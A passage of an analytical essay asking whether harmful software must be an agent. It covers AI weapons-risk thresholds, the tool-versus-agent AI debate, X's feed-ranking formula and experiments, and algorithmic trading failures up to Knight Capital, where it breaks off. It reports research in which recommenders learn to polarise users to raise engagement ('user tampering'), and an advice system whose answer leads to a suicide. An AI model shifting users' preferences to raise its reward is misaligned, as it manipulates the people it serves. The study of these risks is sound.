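Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one such judgement, explains them. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and use known weapons. The CB-2 assessment covers whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work on novel weapons.

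In June 2026 Anthropic decided to treat its newest models as having CB-1 capabilities, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model). It judged that they did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that one of them, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it ran without safeguards. In July it also treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic thought that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain.

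These judgements are more worrying than the trial, but they come from a company assessing its own products, and "treating" a model as dangerous is a precaution that doesn't require proof. The MCNAIR reviewers urged Anthropic to run more tests with people and to commission independent risk assessments. The judgements also concern different models from the trial, in which Hong and colleagues used those of mid-2025. The evidence that these models raise the danger of biological attacks is mixed. It is strongest for computer tasks and the newest models, and weakest for what a novice can do in a laboratory.

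These findings are also hard to apply to one-shot models, because Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model can help someone do, whether it answers single questions or works as part of an agent. OpenAI (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and later added to the system card a description of "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, when Astra works as an agent, it handles harmful requests, such as requests for help planning a violent attack, more safely than its predecessor. Because developers assess and sell one model in both forms, a high risk level for the model doesn't show how much of the risk remains when it only answers questions.

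### The argument over "tool AI"

Long before chatbots, people argued about whether AI would be safer if it only gave advice. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made the best-known case that it would. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of AI far more intelligent than people. He objected, among other things, that the institute seemed to assume such an AI would be an agent.

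His example of an alternative was Google Maps. It considers possible routes, scores them by factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. If the user doesn't like it, they can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in their second step:

1. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D.
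2. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and what the alternatives are. An agent carries out A.

In the 1990s, the mail agent Maxims either suggested an action or took it, depending on its confidence. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate suggesting an action from taking it in almost all modern software, so they could build a highly intelligent AI and leave out the instruction to act. Such a system would have no overall goal, and so no reason to deceive anyone.

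One objection was that a tool might need to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and tell the user what other data would be worth collecting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied later that year that having a person decide whether to carry out a system's plan would give less protection than it seemed to. Suppose the system reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. No human can check this by reading the sequence, so people either ignore the advice or act on faith. Choosing what to tell the user is also harder than it sounds, because a system that selects explanations by some measure of success may find one that meets the measure but causes terrible harm. Yudkowsky gave an example adapted from a reader's comment. A patient asks for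 the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, though the system did nothing except answer a question.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally advises people. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person's approval. Most code acts on its own because consulting a person would take too much effort or add too little.

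Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were mainly concerned with systems that might mislead their users or get out of control. A tool without goals of its own plausibly reduces that risk, but it doesn't stop a user from getting an effective plan for causing harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage that Gwern quotes, warned that even an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, could be misused if it worked exactly as intended. The concern about biological weapons is about this kind of misuse. To be safe against misuse, a tool AI would have to refuse some requests, and whether a system refuses is separate from whether it acts.

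Gwern argued that people would soon turn tools into agents. His first reason was economic. If a person has to approve every action and approval takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A customer service office that spends half its time approving replies can at most double its speed unless it stops approving them. Gwern added that the people who approve actions lose their skills over time and may eventually cause more errors than they correct.

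His second reason was that acting makes systems more intelligent. A program that can choose which data to learn from, or run its own experiments, learns faster than one that must accept whatever data it receives. He also offered a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose only to give advice, so it can match the tool when acting doesn't help and beat it when acting does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. It also covers only performance, not safety, and an agent that is free to do more has more ways to do harm.

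Other writers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to run the tool itself as an agent. *LLMs as a planning overhang* presents advice-only models as "an accelerant" for more dangerous AI, because a later agent could use their plans. It raises the possibility that slowing the development of agents while promoting tools could make things worse. Gwern acknowledged that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents. He also listed a dissent by the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency.

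Developers have since done much of what Gwern predicted, although they also kept selling the tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the trend to companies trying to build the agents that users want. The same model can be a one-shot model in one product and the core of an agent in another, so a regulator who classifies it as a harmless tool may have to reassess it when someone writes a program that feeds its answers back to it.

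### Is the user the agent?

A defender of N can accept that a one-shot model is dangerous and still deny that it is a counterexample. The model's text can't make a weapon unless someone acts on it, so on this view the dangerous system is the model together with the person who uses it. That pair is an agent even on a strict reading of the criteria, because the person acts on their own initiative, pursues a goal, sees what happens and comes back with another question.

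But the person would meet the criteria without the model. The same argument would work for a chemistry textbook, a kitchen knife or a pocket calculator. Franklin called a hammer the instrument of a carpenter, and a carpenter with a hammer is an agent only because the carpenter is. If we draw the boundary this way, every misused tool becomes part of an agent, and a model that only gives advice about chess also forms an agent with its user. N is then true of all misuse, so it can't be used to decide which tools to worry about.

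In the trial by Hong and colleagues, all 153 participants were agents with tools, whether they had language models or only the internet. Both groups were equally agents, so agency can't explain any difference the language models made to what people could do. To find out whether the models were dangerous, the researchers had to vary the tool and keep the kind of user the same.

The objection is more plausible if it counts the user as part of the system only when the user follows the model's instructions without much thought. Gwern describes drivers who follow a navigation app as "appendages" of it. The app uses traffic data to suggest routes, the drivers take them, and their cars change the traffic data the app receives next. The drivers choose their destinations but decide little else, so it seems reasonable to count them and the app as one system. That system runs continuously and affects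 its own later input, so it meets the Franklin-Graesser definition.

The people in the biology studies, by contrast, made their own decisions, sometimes bad ones. Participants in the laboratory trial also watched videos, and they rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the study by Zhang, language models working alone often did better than novices who had the models' help, which would be surprising if the novices had just copied the answers. Somebody planning an attack would also have to supply the purpose, the materials and the physical work, so they would be much more than an appendage.

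Even if a future user obeyed a model completely, including that user in the system would not help the people who have to judge the model before its release. A developer can't know in advance who all the users will be, so the model is the only part of the supposed agent that the developer can test, and the model by itself is not an agent.

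## Recommender algorithms

A recommender algorithm selects which posts, videos or products a person sees. It resembles Gwern's navigation app, whose suggestions change the traffic data it receives next. Like a one-shot model, a recommender only puts content on a screen, but nobody has to ask it a question. When people open an app with nothing particular in mind, it selects what they see first.

### How X builds a feed

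The best-documented example is the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that no other major social network has published parts of its recommendation algorithm. X released code for the feed in January 2026 and expanded it on 15 May. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the January release did not appear to include the weights that determine how posts rank, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "redacted". X added the weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). It still keeps some systems private, including those that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*,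 the company says that publishing these systems would help people evade the rules.

The software builds a new feed for every request. It looks up which accounts the user follows and what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared. Then it collects candidate posts from two sources, one of which is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows.

The other source is a search through everyone else's posts. X (2026) describes the method as a "two-tower model". One half of the model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and the other half turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Suppose the lists had only two entries, one for railways and one for politics. A user with the list (0.9, 0.3) and a railway post with the list (0.8, 0.1) would give

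0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75

while a political post with the list (0.2, 0.7) would give 0.39, so the railway post is the better match. In the real system the lists are much longer, and the model works out the entries during training, so they have no such tidy labels.

The software then removes duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A second model, a neural network adapted from Grok, ranks the rest. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of many actions (JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty). These include actions the post's author would welcome, such as liking, replying and following, and unwelcome ones, such as muting, blocking and reporting. The probabilities depend on the user's history but not on the other posts in the batch.

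The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

Finally, it sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. In the August release, a reply has a weight of 5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Copying a post's link to share it has a weight of 20, and reporting a post −234.

The next table uses X's weights, but the posts and probabilities are invented. One post is a photograph of a restored steam engine. The other claims that cyclists should have to pass a driving test.

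| Action | Weight | Steam engine: probability | Steam engine: contribution | Cyclists: probability | Cyclists: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Press "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Score | | | 0.148 | | 0.244 |

The user is five times as likely to like the post about the steam engine, but the post about cyclists ranks higher because the user is more likely to argue with it. The software also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it. If the user followed only the steam engine's owner, the post about cyclists would still rank higher, with a score of 0.183.

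The negative weights help the user by lowering the scores of posts they are likely to reject. If the predicted chance of pressing "Not interested" on the post about cyclists rose from 0.2% to more than about 0.42%, the post about the steam engine would rank first. People misread these weights after the August release, when they calculated that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 / 0.5 = 468. X's developers replied that the weights apply to the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Without a large weight, such a rare event would hardly affect the score.

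X says that it has removed every "hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, and that it relies mainly on a neural network. But people at the company still chose the weights, and they decided to lower the scores of repeated posts by the same author and to move some posts by little-known authors up to about fifteenth place.

### Replies as a measure of interest

The example depends on treating a reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that tested this assumption. The researchers surveyed 715 X users using a standard scale of 19 values, from humility to hedonism. They then compared each user's "For You" feed with the "Following" feed, which contains posts only from accounts the user has chosen. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts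 that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with things that annoy them, which the algorithm can't distinguish from things that interest them.

X had already noticed part of the problem. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, who wrote in August that predicting replies had contributed more than anything else to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. Angry replies caused people to see more such posts, a positive feedback loop. Bier said that in July the company had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and that this had greatly reduced ragebait. Engadget's writer had not noticed an improvement, and X had not formally responded to the study.

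If the steam engine post came from a friend and the boost multiplied only the reply term, that term would rise from 0.05 to 0.75 and the post's total score to about 0.85. The post about cyclists would then rank a distant second. Changing one number can reverse the ranking, and the affected users wouldn't know about the change.

Reading a recommender's code wouldn't necessarily reveal a bias. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, says that earlier versions of the code openly favoured Elon Musk's posts. In his view, any preference for right-wing content is now inside the trained model, which has learned to treat posts with many reactions as interesting. He argues that populists get more than their share of reactions through insults and emotional language, so Musk no longer needs to ask programmers to favour them. This would explain why a feed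 might lean to one side without being instructed to, but reading the published code can't confirm it because the lean would come from the data.

### Scoring the feed at three boundaries

The choice of system boundary affects a feed's score more than that of any system discussed so far. The narrowest boundary contains only one ranking request. A wider one contains the live service, which answers requests all day and records what users do, while the ranking model stays fixed. The widest also contains the training that turns those records into a new version of the model. All three leave out the users and X's staff.

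| Property | One ranking request | Live service | Service with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Neither reading, if a request counts as one step | Liberal reading, strict reading disputable | Both readings |
| Social ability | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Reactivity | Liberal reading only | Both readings | Both readings |
| Pro-activeness | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading, strict reading disputable |
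| Running over time | Neither reading | Both readings | Both readings |
| Own agenda | Both readings | Both readings | Both readings |
| Effect on later input | Neither reading | Both readings, through users' responses | Both readings, through users' responses |

A recommender handling a single request scores much like a one-shot model. Unlike that model, it meets the strict reading of an agenda, because it compares many posts as ways of getting a reaction, just as ShopBot compared search forms. It still fails the Franklin-Graesser definition because it doesn't run over time and has no later input to affect.

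The live service has both of the missing features. If a user replies to the post about cyclists, the reply joins the history that the service reads at the next request, and the next feed may contain more posts about cyclists. The service therefore meets the Franklin-Graesser definition on a liberal reading. A strict reader could object, as with the library script and its scheduler, that the part that runs all day isn't the part that makes the decisions. Replies change the record that the ranking model reads, but not the model itself. The mail agent Maxims also relied on a record of past cases, but it had little other information to use, whereas X's model has already learned most of what it uses.

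Retraining weakens this objection because it changes the ranking model. When engineers train a new version, its estimates reflect how people responded to feeds that an earlier version chose. If retraining counts as part of the system, the service comes close to meeting the Franklin-Graesser definition even on a strict reading. It may still fall short because X's staff decide when to train, which records to use and what weights to apply, so part of the feedback loop still depends on people.

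The weak notion of agency is harder to satisfy. Even with retraining, the service doesn't negotiate or cooperate with anyone, so on a strict reading it lacks social ability and isn't an agent.

### A field experiment on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, run in the summer of 2023, that tested whether a feed changes people's opinions. Because X then let users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. They recruited active X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov, paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. In all, 4,965 people finished the study.

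Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Some in each group had to switch feeds and the rest kept theirs, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and kept it.

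| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (P = 0.023) | +0.9 (P = 0.400) |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (P = 0.022) | −1.0 (P = 0.452) |
| Did not have a positive view of President Zelensky of Ukraine | +7.4 (P = 0.009) | −0.8 (P = 0.612) |
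| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 (P = 0.025) | +0.2 (P = 0.855) |
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 (P = 0.024) | −1.6 (P = 0.230) |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, and switching it off made no detectable difference. The lack of an effect from switching it off is unlikely to be due to too few participants, since 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party. Switching the algorithm on raised a combined index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This small effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while the views of Democrats hardly changed.

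Gauthier and colleagues also gave participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also had about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal posts. Its posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

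These differences help explain why turning the algorithm off changed so little. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts they would then keep seeing in either feed. The researchers worked out that, after the experiment, these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

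A chronological feed shows the newest posts first. It makes no predictions and has no goal beyond that ordering, so it is about as far from being an agent as software can be. Yet it would have kept showing users the content that the recommender algorithm had introduced, because they had changed which accounts they followed. Inspecting only the software a person uses now would not reveal where the influence came from.

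The difference between the two switches may have another explanation. People who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. The researchers reweighted the data to remove these differences and got similar results, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the surveys didn't cover, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. The experiment also relied mostly on participants' own reports that they had used the assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. It covered only one platform during one summer, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so the effects in 2026 could differ in size or direction.

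### The earlier results from Meta

Before this experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no political effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. Other studies of Meta's platforms also found no evidence that the mix of political content people saw affected their attitudes. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only views like their own.

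The results from X and Meta are compatible, because the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off on X had no effect either. Facebook and Instagram users may have spent years following accounts that the algorithm had introduced to them, in which case changing the order of posts in their feeds would have come too late to show what the algorithm had done. Nobody has tested this explanation on Meta's platforms, and a test would need people who had never used the algorithmic feed.

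Experiments that took people off a platform altogether give some support to the idea that much of the influence lies in whom people follow. Deactivating Facebook accounts in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivation in 2020 reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance. These results fit the idea because leaving a platform removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. They are also consistent with a simpler idea, that using social media at all has effects which no feed setting can remove.

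Another independent team used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down in X's algorithmic feed. This changed how people felt about the opposing party. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on this measure, perhaps because X's own algorithm changed the amount of such content less than the extension did.

### Whether changing opinions counts as harm

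A change of opinion is harder to count as harm than a wrong paycheque. Someone who becomes more conservative after reading conservative posts may be pleased with the change. Newspapers have tried to change readers' opinions for centuries, and few people would call a newspaper dangerous for that alone.

The case for calling it harm is that the influence is large in scale and hard to see. Each user gets a different feed, and the company can change the algorithm's weights at any time, so a feed is harder to criticise than a newspaper's front page, which is the same for every reader. The effect per person is small, but if a million people like those in the experiment switched to the algorithmic feed, about 55,000 more of them would call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. That could matter in a close election, although the experiment did not measure votes. Even people who like the political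 direction of the shift have reason to worry, since a new owner or new weights could push the other way.

Courts have been considering a different kind of harm, to the wellbeing of young users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case about the design of their apps, including features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Because the case wasn't only about the ranking of posts, the verdict doesn't establish how much of the harm came from ranking. It also doesn't bind other courts. The experiment on X found no significant effect on participants' wellbeing from switching the algorithm on or off, but it lasted only seven weeks and its participants were adults, with an average age of about 50.

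If we count these effects as harm, the feed is a weaker counterexample to the necessity claim (N) than Horizon was. A system that handles a single ranking request is not an agent, but one request did not change anyone's politics. The experiment measured the effect of weeks of feeds, during which people responded to posts, followed new accounts and were shown different posts as a result. If we draw the system's boundary widely enough to include the cause of the harm, the system is also an agent on the Franklin-Graesser definition, at least on a liberal reading. The case is therefore consistent with N under that definition, and contradicts N only under a strict reading of the weak notion of agency.

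Whether a recommender algorithm counts as an agent can depend on where an inspector draws the system's boundary, which is a problem for anyone who wants to screen software by agency. X's published code describes what happens within one request. An inspector who treated that as the whole system would classify the feed as a non-agent, while another who read the same files but asked where the user's history came from would classify it as an agent.

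### Why long-term training rewards changing the user

A recommender might change its users as a side effect of showing them popular posts, or because its training rewards the change. The distinction depends on how long a period the rewards cover. A company could use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, to reward a recommender for a user's engagement over weeks or months.

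Suppose a news app has a user who opens five articles a day when it shows a varied selection. If it shows only outraged commentary, the user opens three a day at first, but acquires a taste for it after three days and then opens eight a day. Over ten days the two policies compare as follows:

varied selection: 10 × 5 = 50 articles

outraged commentary: 3 × 3 + 7 × 8 = 65 articles

A system that maximises each day's total would choose the varied selection every day, because five is more than three, and would never discover the user's other possible taste. A system that maximises the ten-day total would change the user first and serve the new taste afterwards. With these numbers, this gives a higher total over any period longer than five days. Nobody has to intend the change, since the reward counts articles regardless of how the user came to want them.

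Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that systems trained over long periods have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They proposed estimating this shift before releasing a recommender. A model trained on records of past interactions predicts how users' preferences would change under the new system. The designers then compare the predicted change with a "safe" one, such as how preferences would drift if the recommender did not interfere, and penalise the system for departing from it. In the paper's experiments, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

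Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call the problem "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023). They used causal models, diagrams that show which quantities influence others, to argue that existing designs for reinforcement learning recommenders do not prevent it. They also trained a small recommender for political posts with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each possible action in each situation. The system consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then show them posts that matched their new views, which they accepted more reliably.

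Both sets of experiments were simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules for how users' preferences responded to what they saw. The results show that a system will exploit such a response if it exists, but not whether real people respond that way. The experiment on X is evidence that a feed can change real opinions, but it didn't test whether the change made anyone easier to engage. Carroll's remedy needs an estimate of how people's preferences would develop without interference, and there may be no record of that for someone who has used algorithmic feeds since childhood.

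The ranking formula that X has published doesn't directly include this incentive. It adds up the user's probable reactions to the current post and has no term for how active the user will be next month. The closest term is the weight of 4 for following the author, which rewards a lasting change in what the user sees. Any effect the algorithm had on opinions in 2023 may therefore have been a by-product of promoting popular posts.

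The choice of weights could still introduce the incentive. Suppose X's engineers tried two sets of weights on different users for a month and kept the set that led to more use of the app. They would be selecting for long-term engagement, even though each ranking was based only on predictions about the next post. If one set increased use by changing what people wanted, the engineers would keep it and would have no reason to notice why it had worked.

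## Automated trading systems

Like a recommender, a trading program changes its own future input, because its trades affect market prices and volumes. X's feed influenced people over weeks, but trading programs can react to one another within a fraction of a second. Two American cases have unusually full official records, the crash of 6 May 2010 and the failure of an order system at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012.

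### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulators for futures and shares. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces its main findings and adds an analysis based on a record of every trade in the market where the crash began.

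That market was for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value rises and falls with the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day of bad economic news from Europe, a group of mutual funds began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Whoever sells an E-Mini gains if shares fall, so the sale was a form of insurance for the shares the funds owned. The official report doesn't name the seller, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the press widely reported that it was Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm said in a statement, included in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, that its managers saw a growing risk that Europe's debt crisis would reach the United States and decided to reduce the funds' exposure quickly.

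The funds used a program with a single rule. It aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This rule is sensible because a very large seller pushes the price down, so it does better to sell quickly when many others are trading and slowly when few are. The rule treats volume as a measure of liquidity, meaning how much someone can sell without moving the price much.

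On the afternoon of the flash crash, trading volume was a poor measure of liquidity. Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the market's total, but sold only about 2,000 to reduce their own holdings. These figures come from the official report, as quoted in the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The sell program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

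By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price of the E-Mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

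The fall had already spread to shares. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people and programs made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors, including some who had told their brokers to sell automatically if a price fell too far. Most prices had recovered by 3:08, but anyone who had sold at the bottom missed the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events shake some people's confidence for a while but probably do little to stop markets from allocating money and risk.

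### How a program can speed itself up

The sell program's loop was an example of positive feedback, because its own sales added to the volume that set its pace. A simple model, with invented numbers apart from the 9%, shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons that have nothing to do with the program. Suppose also that each contract the program sells causes k more to change hands in the same minute, as traders pass it on. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, the market's total is 10,000 + (1 + k) × S, and so

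sales in the next minute = 0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + k) × S) = 900 + 0.09 × (1 + k) × S

Each minute's sales therefore depend on the last minute's, multiplied by 0.09 × (1 + k). The program's sales level off if this factor is below 1 and grow faster and faster if it is above 1. The factor exceeds 1 when 1 + k is greater than 1 / 0.09 ≈ 11.1, which means k is greater than about 10.1. The table shows how the program behaves for three values of k.

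| Contracts sold | k = 0 (factor 0.09) | k = 4 (factor 0.45) | k = 14 (factor 1.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minute 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| Minute 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| Minute 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 5,970 |
| Minute 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 8,959 |
| When sales reach 75,000 | 76th minute | 47th minute | 8th minute |

Even in the last column, the program never sells more than 9% of the previous minute's volume. This kind of limit gives little protection when the program's own sales create the volume. A fixed maximum of 2,000 contracts a minute would have prevented the runaway case, as would an instruction to stop if the price fell by more than, say, 2%.

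The value of k is hard to estimate. Kirilenko and colleagues put the trading during the crash and recovery at about 14 times the size of the sell program. If the program had caused all of it, 1 + k would be 14 and the factor would be 0.09 × 14 = 1.26, enough for the loop to run away. But people would have traded a good deal anyway, and other investors were also selling heavily. The program accounted for about 35,000, or 37%, of the 94,101 contracts that longer-term sellers sold while prices were falling. If it caused only 37% of the trading, the factor drops to about 0.47. These rough figures leave open whether the program's loop could have run away without other sellers.

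### The dispute over the program's role

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied to the official report a day after its release. It said the seller had made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest part of the fall, the 3½ minutes before the price hit bottom. It added that the seller had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again, and that the whole order, which took about 20 minutes, was only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini trading. Waddell & Reed likewise said that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

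CME Group had an interest in defending its own market, but its figures do limit how much the program can be blamed. Other sellers made more than 95% of the sales in the worst minutes, though the program's earlier sales may have prompted some of them. The program's share could be below 5% even though it aimed at 9%, because its target was based on the previous minute's volume. If volume rose by 80% from one minute to the next, the program's share of current trading would fall to 0.09 / 1.8 = 5%.

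Other figures support the official account. While prices were falling, longer-term sellers sold 83,599 more contracts than they bought, and longer-term buyers bought only 49,665 more than they sold. The gap of about 34,000 is very close to the 35,000 contracts the program sold. Short-term traders had to buy the difference, and they would do so only at lower prices. This suggests that the program was large enough to matter, though it doesn't prove that the market would have stayed calm without it, since buyers and sellers might then have behaved differently.

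Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that they didn't cause it but made it worse. Their explanation starts with what these traders do on a normal day. Suppose buyers want only 100 more contracts at the best available price, 1,000.00, and someone is clearly selling. Fast traders sell them those 100 contracts before anyone else can, then immediately offer to buy 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy at the lower price and make 100 contracts × 0.25 points × $50 per point = $1,250. In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of the contracts sold directly to waiting buyers, but 55% of the last 100 sold this way before the price dropped.

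On a calm day this only brings small price changes forward by a few milliseconds. It also makes business riskier for slower market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy from anyone who wants to sell, so they hold less. When a big seller arrives, they soon reach the limit of what they will hold. In about 15 seconds near the bottom, high-frequency traders made 49% of all trades, over 27,000 contracts, while their total holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. Such volume would mislead a program set to sell at 9% of trading volume. Yet the fast traders' holdings followed much the same pattern on 6 May as on the three days before, so the change was in the market around them.

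Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, in *Management Science*, attributes the crash to a breakdown in arbitrage. Arbitrageurs normally connect the many places where Americans trade shares by buying where something is cheap and selling the equivalent where it is expensive. If they stop, a large seller in one place can reach only the buyers there. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, prices in different places stopped matching just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. The program could still be to blame, because a large order does more damage when markets are disconnected. The breakdown would also explain why the market couldn't absorb an order that Waddell & Reed considered routine.

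The US government later alleged that the trader Navinder Sarao had contributed to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he did not intend to trade on, to mislead others. Critics think it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash, since an explanation based on market conditions and the large sell order already fits the data.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was involved in about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program received customers' "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's software and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading centres. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure of SMARS to old code.

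The old code, Power Peg, counted the shares its child orders had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. This was negative feedback, as in a thermostat, since every trade reduced the amount left to trade. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

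In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading scheme that would start at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

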